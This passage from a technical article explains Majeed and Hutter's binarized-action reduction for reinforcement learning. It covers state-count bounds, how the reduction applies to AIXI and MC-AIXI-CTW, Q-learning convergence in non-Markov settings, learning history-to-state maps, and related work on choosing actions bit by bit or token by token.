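number of states ≤ 16(d + 1 − γ)³ / ( γε(1 − γ)² )

In this formula, from the December paper, ε is the gap as a fraction of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), so 0.01 always means one percent. At γ = 0.9, the largest value is 10, so a gap of 0.1 in the earlier formulas becomes 0.01 in this one. The limit for 1,024 actions is then about 1.8 × 10⁸.

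The change of units also affects the powers of 1 − γ. The December paper's introduction compares the new (1 − γ)⁻² with the (1 − γ)⁻⁶ of the first binary limit, but the new figure uses the relative gap and the old one uses the absolute gap. With the absolute gap for both, the improvement is from (1 − γ)⁻⁶ to (1 − γ)⁻³, the rate that Majeed and Hutter had set as a goal in the first paper.

The table compares the four limits at γ = 0.9 and an absolute gap of 0.1.

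| States recorded by | 4 actions | 1,024 actions | 1,048,576 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All action values | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁴⁰⁴ | 10^4,509,957 |
| All action values, binarized | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optimal value, best action and nearly optimal actions | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10³¹⁵ | 10^315,663 |
| Optimal value, best bit and nearly optimal bits, binarized | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁹ |

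With four actions, the repaired merge does slightly better without binarization. With a thousand or more, binarization makes by far the larger difference.

The refinement for the first binary limit also applies to Majeed and Hutter's last limit. No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and counting only the cells below that level replaces the cube of the logarithm with its square. For 1,024 actions, the limit falls to about 1.8 × 10⁷. This suggests that the original limit is not the tightest possible for methods that plan with a surrogate MDP, although Majeed and Hutter write that it might be. They left a matching lower bound for future work, and no later paper appears to have supplied one.

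## What the result offers AIXI and learning agents

Majeed and Hutter's theorem applies to any environment with definite probabilities, wherever those probabilities come from, so it covers AIXI, which plans as if a mixture of hypotheses were its environment. The theorem is less useful to an agent that has to learn from limited experience, because it guarantees that a good series of binary choices exists but not that the agent will find it.

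### AIXI with binary choices

Majeed and Hutter do not discuss AIXI, so the following is an inference from their proof. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves that a mixture of environments is itself an environment. The mixture gives a probability for each next observation and reward after every history, so AIXI's mixture ξ can replace P in their proof. An agent that always picks the better bit in the binarized mixture then takes the same actions as AIXI, except that it may break ties differently.

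The theorem also requires probabilities that add up to 1. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop responding, so its probabilities can add up to less, and we have to rescale them first. The proof would probably work without rescaling, since its last step needs only a sum of at most 1. The discount factor must also be constant. Veness and colleagues define AIXI without discounting, as an agent that maximizes its total reward over the next m steps. In that case the binarized agent needs no λ and looks md bits ahead, which covers the same m rewards.

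It makes no difference whether we binarize the mixture or each hypothesis in it:

ξ̆(responses | bits) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν̆(responses | bits)

Every binarized hypothesis ν̆ gives the dummy responses probability 1, so these responses leave the weights unchanged. The agent learns only when it completes the code for an action, which is when AIXI would learn the same thing.

The weights in this formula still come from the original environments. A designer could instead weight every computable two-action environment by its own simplicity, but that would produce a different agent. Its hypotheses would include environments without a buffer, such as one that gives a reward for every 1. The relative weights of the other hypotheses could also change. For example, suppose the agent has one rewarded choice and two equally weighted hypotheses. Action a yields a reward of 0.8 if the first hypothesis is true,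 action b yields 1 if the second is true, and otherwise they yield nothing. AIXI prefers b, with an expected reward of 0.5 to 0.4 for a. If the first hypothesis is three bits shorter than the second when written for binary actions, it gets eight times the weight, and the new agent prefers a, by 0.71 to 0.11.

Both agents would still learn to predict. Veness and colleagues show that the total expected squared error of AIXI's predictions over all time is at most K(μ) ln 2, where μ is the true environment. For an environment with a 100-bit program, this limit is about 69. With the fresh weights, the program must also describe the buffer and the code. If this takes 20 more bits, the limit rises to 83. The choice of code doesn't affect the theorem, but it can greatly change this limit. If somebody assigned codes to 1,024 actions at random, the list alone would typically take about 8,770 bits,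 and the limit would exceed 6,000.

Neither agent is computable. Both still need a mixture over all programs, and although they compare two values at a time instead of |A|, no algorithm can always determine whether two values are equal.

### Bits in an early approximation of AIXI

MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that Veness and colleagues built, already encoded its actions in binary. It replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. When the agent acts, it adds the action's code to its record and then predicts the next observation and reward bit by bit. In tic-tac-toe, the nine actions take four bits, the 19,683 possible observations take 18, and the reward takes three.

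The binary codes help the agent predict, but it still chooses among whole actions rather than bit by bit. It plans by simulating possible futures and storing the results in a tree, where each decision point has one branch for every action. The search tries every action once before it repeats any.

Veness and colleagues tested their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, on nine problems, from a four-cell maze to a version of Pacman with 10⁶⁰ underlying states. After it had explored and learned, they measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. It matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they were compared. Near-optimal play in tic-tac-toe took 500,000 steps of experience and 2,500 simulations per move, or about four seconds of computation. Active-LZ could not run on tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because at every step it has to go through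 all possible combinations of observation and reward, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW only had to predict 21 bits.

This is good evidence for handling a large set of observations bit by bit, but it isn't evidence about large sets of actions, since none of the nine problems had more than nine actions.

### What becomes cheaper

Binarization does not help an agent that searches every possible future. With 1,024 actions, a search three actions deep has 1,024³ (about a billion) action sequences. The binary version has the same number, 2³⁰, but each original decision now has 1,023 decision points instead of one. The search also has to go ten times deeper to cover the same three actions, because each action becomes a ten-bit code. A search only four bits deep from the start of a code would never reach a reward.

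A selective search might do better. Veness and colleagues used 500 simulations per decision while their agent was learning, too few to try each of 1,024 actions once. An agent searching over bits could divide them between the two values of the first bit and compare the averages. This helps if actions whose codes start with the same bits have similar values. Otherwise, the wrong value of the bit can have the higher average, as in the earlier example with four actions. Majeed and Hutter doubt that their Markov-preserving variant would help much with this type of search.

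They are more hopeful about Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values directly from experience, without a model of the environment. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r′ and arriving in state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r′ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. To find the maximum, the agent must look up the value of every action in the next state. With 1,024 actions, this takes 1,024 values, while a binarized agent compares two values at each of 10 bits, or 20 in total. Majeed and Hutter expect that this could significantly improve Q-learning in huge action spaces, but they leave demonstrating or proving it to future work. Binarization saves computation, but it makes a plain table of values larger.

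Binarization also slows the spread of reward information. When an agent with ten-bit codes receives its first reward, Q-learning changes only the value of the last bit. If the agent repeats the action, the ninth bit's value changes too, and the first bit's value changes only on the tenth attempt. An easy remedy is to wait until the code is complete and then update its bits in reverse order. The agent still does ten updates instead of one, but it needs no extra experience.

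General guarantees for learning algorithms would overstate how much harder binarization makes learning. Majeed and Hutter note that even for MDPs, a cubic dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is the best achievable. At γ = 0.9, ten-bit codes replace 1/(1 − γ) = 10 with 1/(1 − λ) ≈ 95, so the cube grows by a factor of about 870. But these guarantees allow for uncertainty at every step, while nine of the ten steps in each code are completely predictable, so an agent that knows how the buffer works has nothing to learn from them.

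### Q-learning when the states are not Markov

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning assumes an MDP, and the small state maps from the previous section do not produce one. *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2018), an earlier paper by Majeed and Hutter, proves that Q-learning still finds the optimal values if all histories mapped to the same state have exactly the same optimal action values. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. Chapter 7 of Majeed's thesis covers the same subject.

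The reason is that each update pulls an estimate toward the right number, whichever history the agent is in. Suppose the largest error in the table is δ. After history h and action a, the expected target of the update is

Σ P(o′r′ | ha) · [ r′ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The next state's value is wrong by at most δ, so the target is within γδ of Q*(h, a). Other histories in the same state may lead to different next states, but they have the same Q*, so their targets are also within γδ of it. In the earlier example with four observations, 00 and 10 share a state although they have different futures. Once the table is correct, the expected target is 4.737 after either one.

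The condition carries over to binary choices because the value of each bit depends only on the optimal action values of the current history. If a map groups histories whose optimal action values are equal, we can add the bits sent so far to each state, and the values within each new state will also be equal. Q-learning therefore converges in the binarized problem as well.

The theorem requires merged values to be exactly equal, so it does not directly cover extreme state aggregation, which merges values that are only nearly equal. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that Q-learning converges in another class of non-Markov problems, whose long-run averages stabilize. Further conditions are needed for the learned values to be optimal.

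### Finding the map

The 2018 result also assumes that the agent already has a map from histories to states. This is the largest gap between the state bounds and a working agent, because extreme state aggregation uses Q* to build the map. Hutter himself objected in 2014 that an agent that knew Q* could simply take the best action and would not need the map.

He replied that the agent can search for a map without knowing Q*. It starts with a large class of candidates, at least one of which groups histories by value closely enough, and uses a learning method that favors such maps. Under his theorems, it can ignore whether the states are Markov, so it can accept much smaller maps than a method that requires an MDP.

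For any one candidate, the agent can estimate the surrogate MDP by dividing the number of times that action a in state s led to state s′ and reward r′ by the number of times it took a in s. Hutter shows that this fraction converges under fairly weak conditions, even if the states are not Markov. For example, it converges if the long-run frequencies settle and every state-action pair keeps occurring in a fixed share of the steps.

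It is harder to tell whether a candidate map is good. The box from the beginning pays 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. A map with a single state merges all histories. If the agent presses buttons at random, each button pays half of the time, so the surrogate gives both a value of 5. These values are consistent, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, but the surrogate contains no sign that the agent could earn 10.

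Hutter's solution is to compare maps with each other. A map that records the last press has two states, and in each of them switching is worth 10 and repeating is worth 9. A map that records the last two presses has four states, but the values are the same and depend only on the last press. The agent can therefore merge the four states into two without changing any value. It cannot merge those two, because the left button is worth 10 in one state and 9 in the other, so it correctly keeps the map with two states.

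This works perfectly only with unlimited data. With limited data, the agent has to judge whether two estimates really differ, penalize complicated maps, explore enough, and avoid checking every candidate map. Hutter presents his treatment of these problems as a collection of ideas. Chapter 10 of Majeed's thesis covers them and gives two algorithms, one that extends Hutter's comparison and another that searches for the map with the shortest description. Majeed also presents this material as groundwork for future algorithms. In their December 2021 paper, Majeed and Hutter set the problem aside as "orthogonal to this work".

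Binary choices reduce the number of states, but they don't necessarily make it easier to find a useful map from observations to states. In the earlier example with 1,024 actions, the agent needs only two states at the start of a code. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to sort 1,024 observations into two labelled states, and only one or two of them are useful, so the agent needs some prior idea of which maps are plausible.

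Learning a map comes with guarantees if the states must be Markov. Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that builds its map as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the history. The agent tests whether each candidate state behaves like an existing one, merges the two if so, and otherwise keeps the candidate as a new state. With high probability, it learns a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience. But the method merges histories only if the same observations and rewards follow with the same probabilities. Hutter's maps drop that requirement, and Ronca and colleagues write that it is unclear whether automata techniques would still apply.

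### Other agents that choose in steps

The idea of splitting up an action is older than the 2021 paper. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis described it in their 1996 textbook *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* as a way to make actions simpler by making states more complicated. The agent chooses the components of a decision one at a time, and those it has already chosen become part of the state, much as in Majeed and Hutter's variant for MDPs. Jason Pazis and Ronald Parr used binary decisions in 2011 to choose faster among many actions. In 2017, Luke Metz and colleagues applied a sequential method to continuous control that chooses one dimension of a movement at a time.

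Majeed and Hutter seem to have reached the idea independently. They cite the textbook only for linear function approximation and do not cite the other two. They added a proof that the reduction is exact when the environment depends on the whole history, and they used the reduction to shrink the universal bound on the number of states.

Q-Transformer, a 2023 method for training robots from recorded data, also chooses each action one dimension at a time. It applies no discount between dimensions and the full discount γ after the last one. Majeed and Hutter's discount, λ = γ^(1/d), would shrink the value of a partly chosen action, but by the same factor for every option, so both methods choose the same option.

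The same question applies to language models, since a reply can be treated as one action or as a series of actions, one per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so no agent could rate them all. Choosing one token at a time leaves 50,000 options at each step.

Catt, Hutter and Veness (2021) build on Majeed and Hutter's paper in *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation*. Their agent also chooses each action as a string of bits, but a predictive model determines the code, so likely actions get shorter strings. They illustrate this with a language model trained on nine megabytes of grandmaster chess games. In a common opening position, the standard reply a6 takes two bits and the odd move Nh6 takes 15. An agent that chose bits at random would therefore play a6 about a quarter of the time and Nh6 about once in 33,000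 tries, whereas with equal-length codes it would play both equally often.

Short codes for sensible moves also let a search look further ahead along plausible lines. In Majeed and Hutter's example, four sensible moves, two for each side, take 10 bits to encode, while four senseless ones take 40. If every position offered 32 moves, a fixed-length code would need 20 bits for either sequence.

The drawback is that a constant λ no longer works, because the number of bits varies from one action to the next. Catt and colleagues write that the right discount would have to depend on the history, which they consider technically and computationally difficult. They avoid this by summing rewards over a fixed number of original steps without discounting. They prove that the values of their two problems agree, but only for MDPs, and they report no learning experiments. They say plain binarization can be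 useful but warn that it often lengthens the planning horizon and in many circumstances brings no benefit.
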